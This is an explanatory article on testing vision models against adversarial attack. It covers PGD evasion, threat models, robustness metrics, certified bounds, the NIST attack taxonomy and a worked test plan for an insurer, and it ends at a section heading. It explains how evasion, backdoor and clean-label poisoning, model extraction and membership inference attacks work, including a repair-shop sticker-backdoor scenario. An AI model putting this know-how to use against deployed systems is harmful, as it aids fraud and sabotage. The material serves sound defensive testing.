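# Independent testing of vision models against standard classes of attack

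## What a robustness test of a vision model measures

A vision model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns a judgement about what the image shows. Carmakers use them to read traffic signs, banks to check faces, and websites to filter uploaded pictures. Developers usually report how often a model is right on ordinary images. A robustness test measures how often it is still right after someone has deliberately altered the images to make it fail.

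An image classifier scores every class on a fixed list and returns the class with the highest score. Researchers often test classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, or on ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes. An object detector returns a list of boxes around the things in an image, each with a class label and a confidence score, so it can fail in more ways. It may miss a pedestrian, for example, or put a box on an empty stretch of road.

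An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, often with a change that people barely notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies altering the input to a finished model as an evasion attack. Tampering with the training data or the model's parameters before deployment is a poisoning attack. The basic measurements of robustness were developed for evasion attacks.

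### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the simplest account of why barely visible changes can fool a model. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Suppose each value runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), the weights have an average size of 0.01, and the attacker can change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, a limit called the perturbation budget.

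The attacker raises every value whose weight is positive and lowers every value whose weight is negative. Each change shifts the score by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 shifts push the same way:

$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

In general, the shift is $\epsilon m n$, the budget times the average weight size times the number of inputs. If the right answer was ahead by less than 0.96, the model now gives the wrong one. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because the effects of its changes to individual inputs mostly cancel out. With 3,072 equal-sized weights, a typical random pattern shifts the score by about 0.017, about 55 times less than the pattern chosen for the attack. This is why a model can handle grainy photographs well and still fail under attack.

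Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly because designers build them from parts that are easy to train. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey of attacks on camera systems, lists this as one of three families of explanation and reports no consensus. Testers don't need to settle the question, because the attacks work whichever explanation is right.

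### How an attacker searches for the worst change

In a linear model the weights give away the most damaging change. In a deep network they do not, so the attacker has to search. The search uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Training a model means adjusting its parameters to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem as

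$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $L$ the loss, $\delta$ the change to the image and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes that the budget allows.

The standard way to search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker starts from the original image plus a little random noise within the budget, then computes the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that would raise the loss. Next the attacker moves every value a small fixed step in that direction. Some values may now lie outside the budget, and the attacker puts each of those back to the nearest allowed value, which is the projection. Then the whole cycle repeats:

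$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each value's gradient, and $\Pi$ is the projection. The method raises the loss by descending on its negative, which is why the name includes "descent". If a pixel value is 100 on a scale from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, the value may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103 and the gradient stays positive, steps of 2 take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection returns it to 108.

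Repeating the step matters because the gradient changes as the image changes. Mądry and colleagues attacked the same unmodified CIFAR-10 model in three ways, each with a budget of 8/255. The model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 56.1% after a single large step, 50.0% after seven small steps, and 45.8% after twenty.

### The threat model

A robustness score means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could disprove a claim of robustness. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit. A particular wrong answer is harder to produce.

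A robustness test must limit what the attacker can change, because an unlimited attacker always wins. Mądry and colleagues point out that anyone who may move each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The usual limits per pixel are 8/255 of that range for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, small enough that the correct label should stay the same. These limits are mathematically convenient, but they poorly describe a person with a printer and some tape, who can change a small area a great deal. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits do not match real threats well, but argue that a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. The argument is weaker for an attacker who can change only the physical scene, since distance, light and the camera all affect how a sticker appears in the image.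 A good score within the 8/255 limit is not evidence that a model can withstand stickers.

Attackers can have different degrees of knowledge about a model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and so can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with white-box access, even though it may sound unrealistic for a commercial product. They follow an old principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

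In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target model's internals builds an attack on a different model and uses it on the target. This works because models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes, but it is usually weaker than a direct attack. When Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 model with the seven-step attack, it classified 50.0% of the images correctly under direct attack, 64.2% when the images were made using a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they were made using a copy with no robustness training.

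An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. By the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker builds it after the defence is complete, uses knowledge of that defence, and is restricted only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the tester needs a new attack. White-box access alone does not make a test adaptive, because a tester who has every parameter of a model can still run an old attack on its default settings. That attack may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues concluded in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each must be carefully tuned to its defence. A serious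 test therefore takes skilled people, time and money.

### Three metrics and their denominators

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images it still gets right under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. Testers usually count only attacks on images the model first got right, since there is no point in attacking an image it already gets wrong.

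Suppose a tester uses 1,000 images. The model is right on 900 before the attack and on 450 after it.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 450 of 1,000 | 45% |
| Attack success rate, over images first right | 450 of 900 | 50% |
| Attack success rate, over all images | 550 of 1,000 | 55% |

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines attack success rate over the whole dataset, as in the last row, so the 100 images that the model got wrong before the attack count as successes for the attacker. Other terms also vary. *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for HEART library, a software package used in such tests, defines "robust" performance over all images and "adversarial" performance over only those the model got right before the attack. In the example, these would be 45% and 50%.

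The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. A second model might be right on 600 of the same images before the attack and 360 after it. Its attack success rate is 40%, which looks better than the first model's 50%, but it is right on fewer images under attack and far fewer without one. A seller who advertises only the attack success rate can therefore make the worse product look safer. Clean accuracy is also worth reporting because, as Carlini and colleagues argue, even a small loss of it may outweigh the benefit of robustness where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm.

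Combining several attacks raises a similar problem. Suppose one attack breaks 300 of the 900 images and another also breaks 300, with 150 in common. Either attack alone leaves a robust accuracy of 60%. But a real attacker can use whichever attack works on a given image. Together the two break 450 images, so robust accuracy is 45%. An image should therefore count as safe only if no attack in the test breaks it.

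For object detectors, testers usually compare mean average precision, rather than accuracy, before and after the attack. This score summarises how well the predicted boxes and labels match the true ones. Testers often also separately count objects that vanished, objects detected where none exist and objects given the wrong label. These counts matter because an average over many classes can hide the loss of an important one, such as pedestrians.

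### An upper limit, and a proven lower one

Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. There are too many possible changes to check them all. With a budget of 8 brightness levels up or down, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, so the number of possible images can have about 3,780 digits. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method is fast in every case.

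So testers attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, but a failed attack proves only that this search, with these settings, found nothing. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a weaker attack gives a higher score. This effect explains the fall from 56.1% to 45.8% in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The true figure may be lower still, because 45.8% is only the lowest that those particular attacks reached.

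Developers can overstate a model's robustness without meaning to. Cinà and colleagues compared versions of the same attack in different software libraries, scoring each by how close it came to the best result from all the attacks they ran. On CIFAR-10, one version scored 90.9% and another 26%. A developer who happened to install the second would report a more robust model than one who tested it with the first.

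Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every change within the stated budget. It counts only the images for which a mathematical proof shows this. One way to get such a proof is to feed the network a range for each pixel value instead of a single number, and to work out, layer by layer, the range that every class score could take. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the proof succeeds. The ranges tend to grow wider than they need to be, so the proof can fail on an image that the model would classify correctly under every allowed change.

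*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both limits for a CIFAR-10 model at 8/255. The model was right on 53.69% of unaltered images and on 36.69% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and its certified accuracy was 35.84%. Its true robust accuracy on those test images lies between the last two figures, which are less than one percentage point apart. The "teacher" model from which it had learned was right on 73.55% of unaltered images and 41.99% under attack, but the teacher's certified accuracy was roughly zero because the proof software failed on each of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds. The teacher may well be more robust than the certified model, but nobody can prove it, and the certified model is almost twenty points less accurate on unaltered images.

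Proofs for larger images long seemed out of reach. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, got there by changing the classifier. Theirs adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the top class wins with probability at least $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability at most $p_B$, then no change shorter than

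$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the answer, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the safe radius is about 0.64. This budget limits the overall length of the change and not the change to each pixel, so a radius of 1.0 covers moving one value by the full 255 levels or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. On ImageNet the method certified 49% of images within a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. Because the probabilities come from sampling, the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with certainty.

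A certificate also covers only the images checked and changes to them no larger than the chosen budget.

### Who runs the test

The tester chooses the budget, the attacks and the metric, and each choice can change the score. In practice, the tester is the developer, a laboratory the developer pays, a buyer or government body, or outside researchers the developer does not pay.

The usual labels for who ran a test don't help much. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* uses "first party" for the supplier, "second party" for the purchaser or user and "third party" for an independent body, with government as a separate category. Writers on AI often use these terms differently. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, a second party is a contractor. A "second-party test" can therefore mean a test by the customer or by a laboratory the seller hired, so it is safer to describe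 the tester in plain words.

Developers have the best access, since they hold the parameters and know how the defence works, but they also gain from a high score. A paid laboratory can be skilled and more independent, but it relies on the client for its fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes safeguards such as disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from choosing an auditor for leniency, and freedom for auditors to set their own metrics. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites reports of developers who restricted access to model details or demanded results at very short notice. Both papers are mainly about the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI, but a laboratory paid to test face recognition has the same kind of client.

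A group can also take part in a test without controlling it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers. They describe a 2025 international exercise in which Kenyan researchers wrote tasks and translated data, but no record shows that Kenya ran the models. By that standard, a buyer has tested a model if it chooses the attacks, but not if it only watches a supplier's demonstration. A buyer who chooses the attacks also has good reason to want an accurate result, because it bears the losses if the model fails.

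Unpaid outside researchers can choose their own attacks and have no obligations to the developer. However, they are biased toward finding failures, since breaking a model makes a better paper than finding it sound. They also often lack access to the model's parameters, which can make the model look more robust than it is. On the CIFAR-10 model above, an outsider limited to the seven-step transfer attack would have reported 64.2% robust accuracy, while the developers, with full access, reported 45.8%.

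## From the NIST attack taxonomy to a test plan

Researchers have published far more attacks than any tester could run. By July 2024, Vassilev and colleagues had counted more than 11,000 papers since 2021 on attacking and defending machine-learning models. Their taxonomy for NIST (NIST AI 100-2e2025) sorts the most widely studied attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A tester can work out these three things for a likely attacker, then look up the attacks that fit.

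### What the taxonomy contains

NIST published the taxonomy in March 2025. Its six authors came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and creates no legal requirement or defence.

NIST issued a corrected file of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues in April 2025, changing the authors' affiliations and the descriptions of figures. In June 2025 it noted an error on page x and left the correction to a future revision. Page x holds the index of attack classes for predictive AI, so anyone who copies a class number from it should check the number against the chapter on that attack. The eight numbers in the table below are the same in the index and the chapters. NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the official page lists no newer edition, and workshop slides from January 2026 still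 listed the 2025 edition (NIST, 2026).

The taxonomy classifies attacks along five dimensions. The first is the type of system. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to its input, while generative AI produces text or images. Vision models can be predictive, like a traffic-sign classifier, or generative, like a chatbot that answers questions about photographs. The second dimension is the stage of the life cycle, training or deployment. The third is the attacker's goal, which for predictive AI can be to make the system slow or useless (an availability breakdown), to make it give answers that suit the attacker (an integrity violation), or to learn about the training data or the model (a privacy compromise). The last two dimensions are the attacker's capabilities and knowledge.

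For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities:

- **Training data control:** the attacker can add or alter some of the training images.
- **Model control:** the attacker can change the model's parameters.
- **Testing data control:** the attacker can alter the images that the finished model receives.
- **Label limit:** the attacker cannot choose the labels of the training images. This is really a restriction on the attacker, and it separates "clean-label" attacks from ordinary poisoning.
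- **Source code control:** the attacker can alter the training code or a library that it uses.
- **Query access:** the attacker can submit images and see the model's answers.

The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge of the model, from white-box through grey-box to black-box. An attack is grey-box if, for example, the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. The definition of a white-box attack also includes adaptive attacks, so a laboratory could report white-box testing as NIST defines it without having run an adaptive attack. A buyer who wants one should name it in the contract.

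Each class has a number whose prefix gives its category: NISTAML.01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy, .04 for misuse (generative AI only) and .05 for the supply chain. The index lists 15 distinct classes for predictive AI, but they overlap. Black-box evasion has its own number, although it is evasion by an attacker who knows less about the model, and clean-label poisoning appears under both availability and integrity. The number of classes a test covered is therefore a poor measure of how much of the risk it covered.

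### From attack class to test

The taxonomy describes attacks and defences but does not set out how to test for them. In the table, N marks what Vassilev and colleagues state, L marks common practice in other studies, and D marks an inference from how the attack works. An N beside a test means the taxonomy describes the method, usually as something an attacker does.

| Attack class | Capability needed | Representative test | Metric |
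|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion (NISTAML.022) | Testing data control (N) | Projected gradient descent with full access to the model (N) | Robust accuracy at a stated budget (L) or smallest successful change (N) |
| Black-box evasion (.025) | Query access (N) | Alter an image step by step, guided only by the model's scores or labels (N) | Attack success rate and queries needed (L) |
| Backdoor poisoning (.023) | Control of training and testing data, or of source code (N) | Search the model for a pattern that sends most images to one class (N) | Trigger success rate, and share of deliberately planted backdoors found (D) |
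| Clean-label backdoor (.021) | As for backdoor poisoning, but without control of labels (N) | Train a copy on some correctly labelled images that carry a trigger (N) | Trigger success rate for each share of altered training images (D) |
| Energy-latency (.014) | Query access (N) | Search for the images that take longest to process (D) | Added time or energy per image (D) |
| Model extraction (.031) | Query access (N) | Train a copy on the model's answers (N) | Agreement between copy and original after a set number of queries (D) |
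| Membership inference (.033) | Query access (N) | Compare the model's loss on training images and on new images (N) | Training images recognised at a low false-alarm rate (N) |
| Supply-chain model poisoning (.051) | Control of a model or component that a supplier provides (N) | Check where each file came from, then search for backdoors (D) | Share of components with a verified origin (D) |

Five of the seven remaining classes are forms of poisoning. Ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal poisoning that makes a model less accurate overall. Targeted poisoning changes the answer for only a few images chosen by the attacker, and a tester who doesn't know which images has little chance of finding it. The other two classes are privacy attacks, which reconstruct training data or reveal facts about the training set as a whole.

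**Evasion.** In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran a typical white-box evasion test on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about pictures. They altered the images using projected gradient descent and measured how far accuracy fell. Llama was less accurate on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially when the changes were larger. Because the choice of measure can change the ranking, a test plan should specify the measure in advance.

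A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient but can estimate it from the model's scores. If $u$ is a direction of change and $h$ a small step, two queries give the slope of the loss in that direction:

$$\frac{L(x+hu)-L(x-hu)}{2h}$$

Estimating one gradient with two queries for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would take 6,144 queries. Newer methods choose their queries more carefully, and Vassilev and colleagues report that these methods typically need fewer than 1,000 to fool a classifier. An attacker who sees only the final label can start from an image the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong.

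A tester should report the hours of skilled work an attack took as well as the number of queries. Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by queries, which can mislead. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which competitors altered the code of ten phishing pages, fake web pages that steal passwords, to get them past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, a pair of security scientists, did a lot of skilled work by hand and submitted their last entry on day 42. The team that used 608 queries was one person who had finished by day 12, and the team that used 9,982 had probably automated the job. Elapsed time is also an imperfect measure, because the winners were deliberately waiting to see how their rivals did.

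**Backdoors.** In the simplest backdoor attack on an image classifier, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The model learns to connect the patch with that class. It can still do well on ordinary images, so a clean accuracy test may miss the backdoor. The trigger can also be a physical object. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition.

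A buyer who does not know the trigger has to search for it. One way is to find, for each class, the smallest pattern that sends most test images to that class. A class that needs an unusually small pattern is suspicious. This method assumes that the trigger always looks the same and sits in the same place, so it can miss a trigger that changes with the image. Another way is to train a second model to recognise backdoored models, but this requires first training thousands of example models. Vassilev and colleagues also cite work on backdoors that are undetectable even in theory, though nobody has yet shown that they are practical. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. A tester can make a negative result more informative by planting several backdoors in copies of the model and reporting how many the search finds.

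In a clean-label attack, somebody else labels the images, so the attacker has to add the trigger to correctly labeled images. The attacker usually has to alter more images this way, but the attack is a realistic threat wherever a company collects images from the public and labels them itself.

An **energy-latency attack** increases the computation a model needs to process an input. For instance, an image can make an object detector propose thousands of boxes, which then take longer to sort. For a camera in a moving car, a half-second delay can be as bad as a wrong answer. The tester should measure both the average and the slowest processing times on the hardware the product will use.

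**Privacy.** Model extraction is often a step towards another attack. Exact copies are impossible, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, but a copy that behaves like the original is enough for a transfer attack.

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular image was in the training set. The simplest method predicts that it was if the model's loss on the image is lower than its average loss on the training data. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 training images and 1,000 new ones, and a method recognises 20 of the training images with no false alarms. Its accuracy is 51% (1,020 correct out of 2,000), which is close to chance, but it has correctly exposed 20 people's pictures. The metric in the table therefore counts the training images recognised at a low false-alarm rate. To run the test, the tester needs a list of training images, which usually only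 the supplier has.

**Supply chain.** A supplier's model can contain a backdoor that somebody else added, perhaps through a downloaded base model or an altered library. The taxonomy describes an attack that changes only the random numbers used in training and makes the model worse at recognising chosen classes. Inspecting the training images would not reveal it. Vassilev and colleagues call robustness to supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem". For now, a buyer depends mostly on records of who made each part and who could have changed it.

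### What real attackers do

A taxonomy of research papers shows which attacks are possible, but a tester with limited money also needs to know which are likely. ATLAS, a catalogue published by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, can help. NIST groups attacks by their goal and the capabilities they need, while ATLAS describes the steps that attackers take, from gathering information to doing damage, and links them to case studies. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics (the attackers' aims at each step), 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. A later count by EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation, gives 16 tactics, 170 techniques and 57 case studies.

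The most useful part of ATLAS for a test plan is its maturity label. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means there is stronger evidence for it, and "realized" means attackers have used it in real incidents. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that users can now filter the catalogue by this label and that MITRE updates the catalogue monthly. Much of the recent growth concerns language models and AI agents, so less of the new material applies to testing traffic-sign cameras.

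Incident records of adversarial attacks are also scarce. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures in August 2022, "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. This may mean that such attacks are rare, or that victims don't notice them or prefer not to report them.

Apruzzese and colleagues therefore looked at a security company's own records. The company's phishing detector used several image classifiers to compare screenshots of web pages with the appearance of well-known brands. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 screenshots as uncertain and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked like possible attempts to fool the classifiers. Most of the rest were unlike anything in the training data, such as pages with a new logo.

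The phishers behind those 100 pages used simple tricks that could be done without computing gradients or knowing anything about machine learning. They changed the style of the company's name in 25 pages, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped images in 20, and some pages combined several tricks.

Vassilev and colleagues use the study as one of their main real-world examples of evasion, and conclude that the attackers did not use optimisation. Apruzzese and colleagues were more careful, even though Hyrum Anderson is an author of both works. They wrote that they could not be certain, because it is extremely hard to tell from a finished image how somebody made it. The sample also contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so an optimised attack that made the detector confidently wrong would never have reached the analysts.

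A larger study supports the main finding. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2025), Ji, Lee and colleagues collected about 451,000 real phishing pages, tested seven detectors and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Phishers often got through by removing a logo or changing its colour. But when the researchers made optimised changes to logos, these also fooled detectors that rely on logos, and changes made for one detector worked on others. One of the seven, PhishZoo, caught 78.25% of phishing pages but also flagged 93.2% of legitimate ones.

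These studies partly support the objection that a taxonomy encourages box-ticking. A laboratory could run projected gradient descent, record evasion as tested and never try a blurred logo. It could then spend as much again on membership inference for a product whose training images are all public. Raff, Benaroch and Farris go further and argue that most real applications may not immediately need models that withstand adversarial attacks. Such models are expensive and less accurate, and other design choices may remove the risk.

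The consultancy Thoughtworks takes nearly the opposite view in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), its assessment of the catalogue. In its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary either overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. Both dangers are real, and testers can address them by using the list of classes to find attacks nobody had thought of, but not to decide how much effort each deserves. To decide that, the tester has to estimate how much money and effort each attack would take and what a real attacker would gain from it. Within each class, the plan should include both the strongest attack and the easiest one that might work. It should also keep optimised attacks even though criminals have not used them so far, since they become easier to carry out as soon as someone publishes a simple tool.

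### A test plan for an insurer

Suppose an insurer buys a model that estimates the cost of repairing a car from the customer's photographs. The insurer pays claims of up to $2,000 automatically and sends larger ones to a human assessor. The most likely attacker is a customer, or a repair shop working with customers, who wants the model to estimate $1,900 for a scratch that costs $400 to repair. In NIST's terms, this attack is an integrity violation at deployment.

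The fraudster chooses the angle, light and crop, and can put mud or tape on the car, edit the file, or send a picture of a different car. The NIST taxonomy calls this capability testing data control. A customer normally has no control over the supplier's training images, labels or code.

How much the fraudster knows about the model depends on where it runs. The fraudster knows very little if it runs on the insurer's servers, but if it runs inside the phone app, the fraudster has a copy of the file and may be able to extract the parameters. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps that use machine learning, in which 41% of the apps did not protect their models at all. The insurer should ask where the model runs before planning anything else.

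Each claim produces one offer, and a customer who makes twenty claims will attract attention. But many apps show an instant estimate. If this one does so before the customer submits a claim, a fraudster can freely test hundreds of versions of a photograph. That feature largely determines whether black-box evasion and model extraction are serious threats. Limiting the number of estimates per customer might improve security more than making the model more robust.

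The insurer should start by testing simple tricks. It could take 500 past claims that its assessors have priced and alter copies of the photographs by blurring them, darkening them, photographing them again from a screen, cropping out undamaged parts, or lengthening a scratch. It should also submit photographs from other people's claims.

The model returns a dollar amount instead of a class, so the insurer has to define a successful attack. It might require the estimate to rise by more than $500 and stay within the $2,000 limit. The insurer also needs a baseline, because two honest photographs of the same dent may give estimates that are $200 apart. If such estimates often differ by $500, the model has an accuracy problem that security testing won't fix.

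The tester should next try black-box evasion through the real app, with as many attempts as a customer would have. This test should attack the whole claims process, not just the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the software that prepares images for a model. The attack changes the picture's content before it reaches the model, so the model correctly describes the wrong picture. An insurer's app probably shrinks every photograph, so a test that feeds already shrunken images straight to the model would miss this attack. Other parts of the process may also stop attacks that the model cannot. Facebook's anti-spam system, for example, looks for automated behaviour and fake accounts before it judges the content of a post.

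White-box evasion can come third if the model stays on the servers, but should come first if it runs on the phone. The insurer needs the supplier's help to run this test, so it should put the right to the test in the contract before paying. Many suppliers compress models for phones by storing each parameter with less precision. Vassilev and colleagues warn that compression can introduce new weaknesses, so the tester needs the compressed version that customers will use.

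Energy-latency tests can wait, because a customer gains nothing by slowing the model down and a time limit for each photograph deals with most of the problem. Model extraction tests can also wait if the app gives no instant estimates. Membership inference tests are irrelevant to fraud, but they may belong in a separate privacy review because photographs of damaged cars can show number plates and people's homes.

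The insurer can search for backdoors itself, but a clean result would prove little, so it should also ask the supplier for records of where the training images came from, who labelled them, which base model the supplier started from and where it got that model, and which code and libraries it used. It should also ask for a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The insurer can use the fingerprint to confirm that the model it installs is the one it tested, but not that the model is free of backdoors.

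The plan changes if the insurer retrains the model on its own customers' photographs. A dishonest repair shop could then put the same small sticker on every badly damaged car before photographing it. The assessors would correctly label those photographs as expensive damage, and the model might learn to connect the sticker with high costs. Later the shop could put the sticker on a car with only a scratch. This would be a clean-label backdoor built entirely from genuine claims. In each of the real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe (a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware scanner), attackers exploited a system that kept learning from what users sent it.

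The insurer can test this by adding a sticker to 0.1%, 1% and 5% of the expensive cases in a copy of the training set, retraining the model each time and measuring how much the sticker raises the estimate for a scratched car. If the effect appears only at 5%, a single repair shop probably can't send enough photographs to cause it. If it appears at 0.1%, the insurer would need to watch where its training photographs come from.

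### What the taxonomy leaves to the tester

The insurer now knows which tests to run, but it still has to decide how to run them and what counts as a pass. The taxonomy gives no perturbation budgets for any kind of product, no pass marks and no test protocol (how many images to use, which attack settings to choose and how to report the results). Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend a level of risk tolerance because, they say, it depends too much on the application. They say their taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how an organisation should decide whether to use a system, given the attacks and the available defences. According to the National Law Review, NIST is developing more detailed guidance on securing AI systems in a separate set of documents.

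Leaving out pass marks is defensible. A success rate of 1% might be acceptable to an insurer that loses $1,500 each time, and unacceptable for a car that fails to see a stop sign. But someone has to choose the figure, and the choice determines the size of the test. If an attack really works on 1% of photographs, a tester who tries it on 300 of them has about a 5% chance of seeing no success at all:

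$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

If 300 attempts all fail, that is reasonable evidence that this particular trick works less than 1% of the time. To show that it works less than 0.1% of the time, the insurer would need about 3,000 failed attempts.

The taxonomy lists no benchmarks (fixed sets of tests for comparing models) for image classifiers or object detectors, so a buyer can't avoid these choices by picking an established one from it. Those it lists are for language models and AI agents. Vassilev and colleagues complain that the whole field lacks reliable benchmarks for defences against evasion and poisoning. Papers differ in their assumptions and methods, so their results are "routinely incomparable".

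They also want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. Few do this thoroughly, because it is difficult and slow. Many defences that looked strong when published soon failed against attacks their developers had not foreseen.

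## Why a developer's own benchmark can overstate robustness

In a developer-chosen benchmark, the developer or seller of a model chooses the attacks, images or metric. Such a test can give too high a score even if everyone involved is honest. The argument has four steps:

1. A test by attack gives a score only as low as the strongest attack tried.
2. The developer chooses the attacks, the budget, the images and the metric, and decides when to stop.
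3. The developer gains from a high score.
4. The published score therefore tends to be higher than the accuracy that a determined attacker would leave.

Weak attacks can't raise certified accuracy, because it rests on proofs. Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of defence that have proved resilient: adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels), randomised smoothing, and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof. For models with these defences, the measured score may be close to the true one. But formal verification takes a lot of computation and is hard to apply to large networks, so testers have to rely on attacks for most models. The proof software can also be wrong. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing that also introduces a testing tool, cites a study that found bugs in three established verification programs.

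Public benchmarks remove many of the developer's choices. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses the same set of attacks at the same budget for every model in a category. Developers still decide which benchmark to enter and whether to advertise the result, and they can tune a model to attacks they know in advance. Removing every choice would not help, because an adaptive attack has to fit the defence, and the developer usually knows the defence best.

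Developers also have something to lose from an inflated score. A company that hopes to sell cameras to the same carmaker for ten years has good reason to find their weaknesses before a criminal does. This gives it a reason to run hard tests, but a weaker reason to publish the results. A misleading score also hurts the developer only if somebody notices, and a customer who mistakes an attack for an ordinary error won't blame the robustness test.

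Even if all the steps hold, the argument only compares the developer's score with the model's accuracy under a determined attack. It does not show that an outside tester would report a lower score than the developer. An outsider with poor access may report a higher one. A developer who attacks hard with full access may even report a lower accuracy than the model would have under most real attacks, since few attackers have the model's parameters. Only evidence can show whether developers report higher scores than outsiders.

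### How a score rises without fraud

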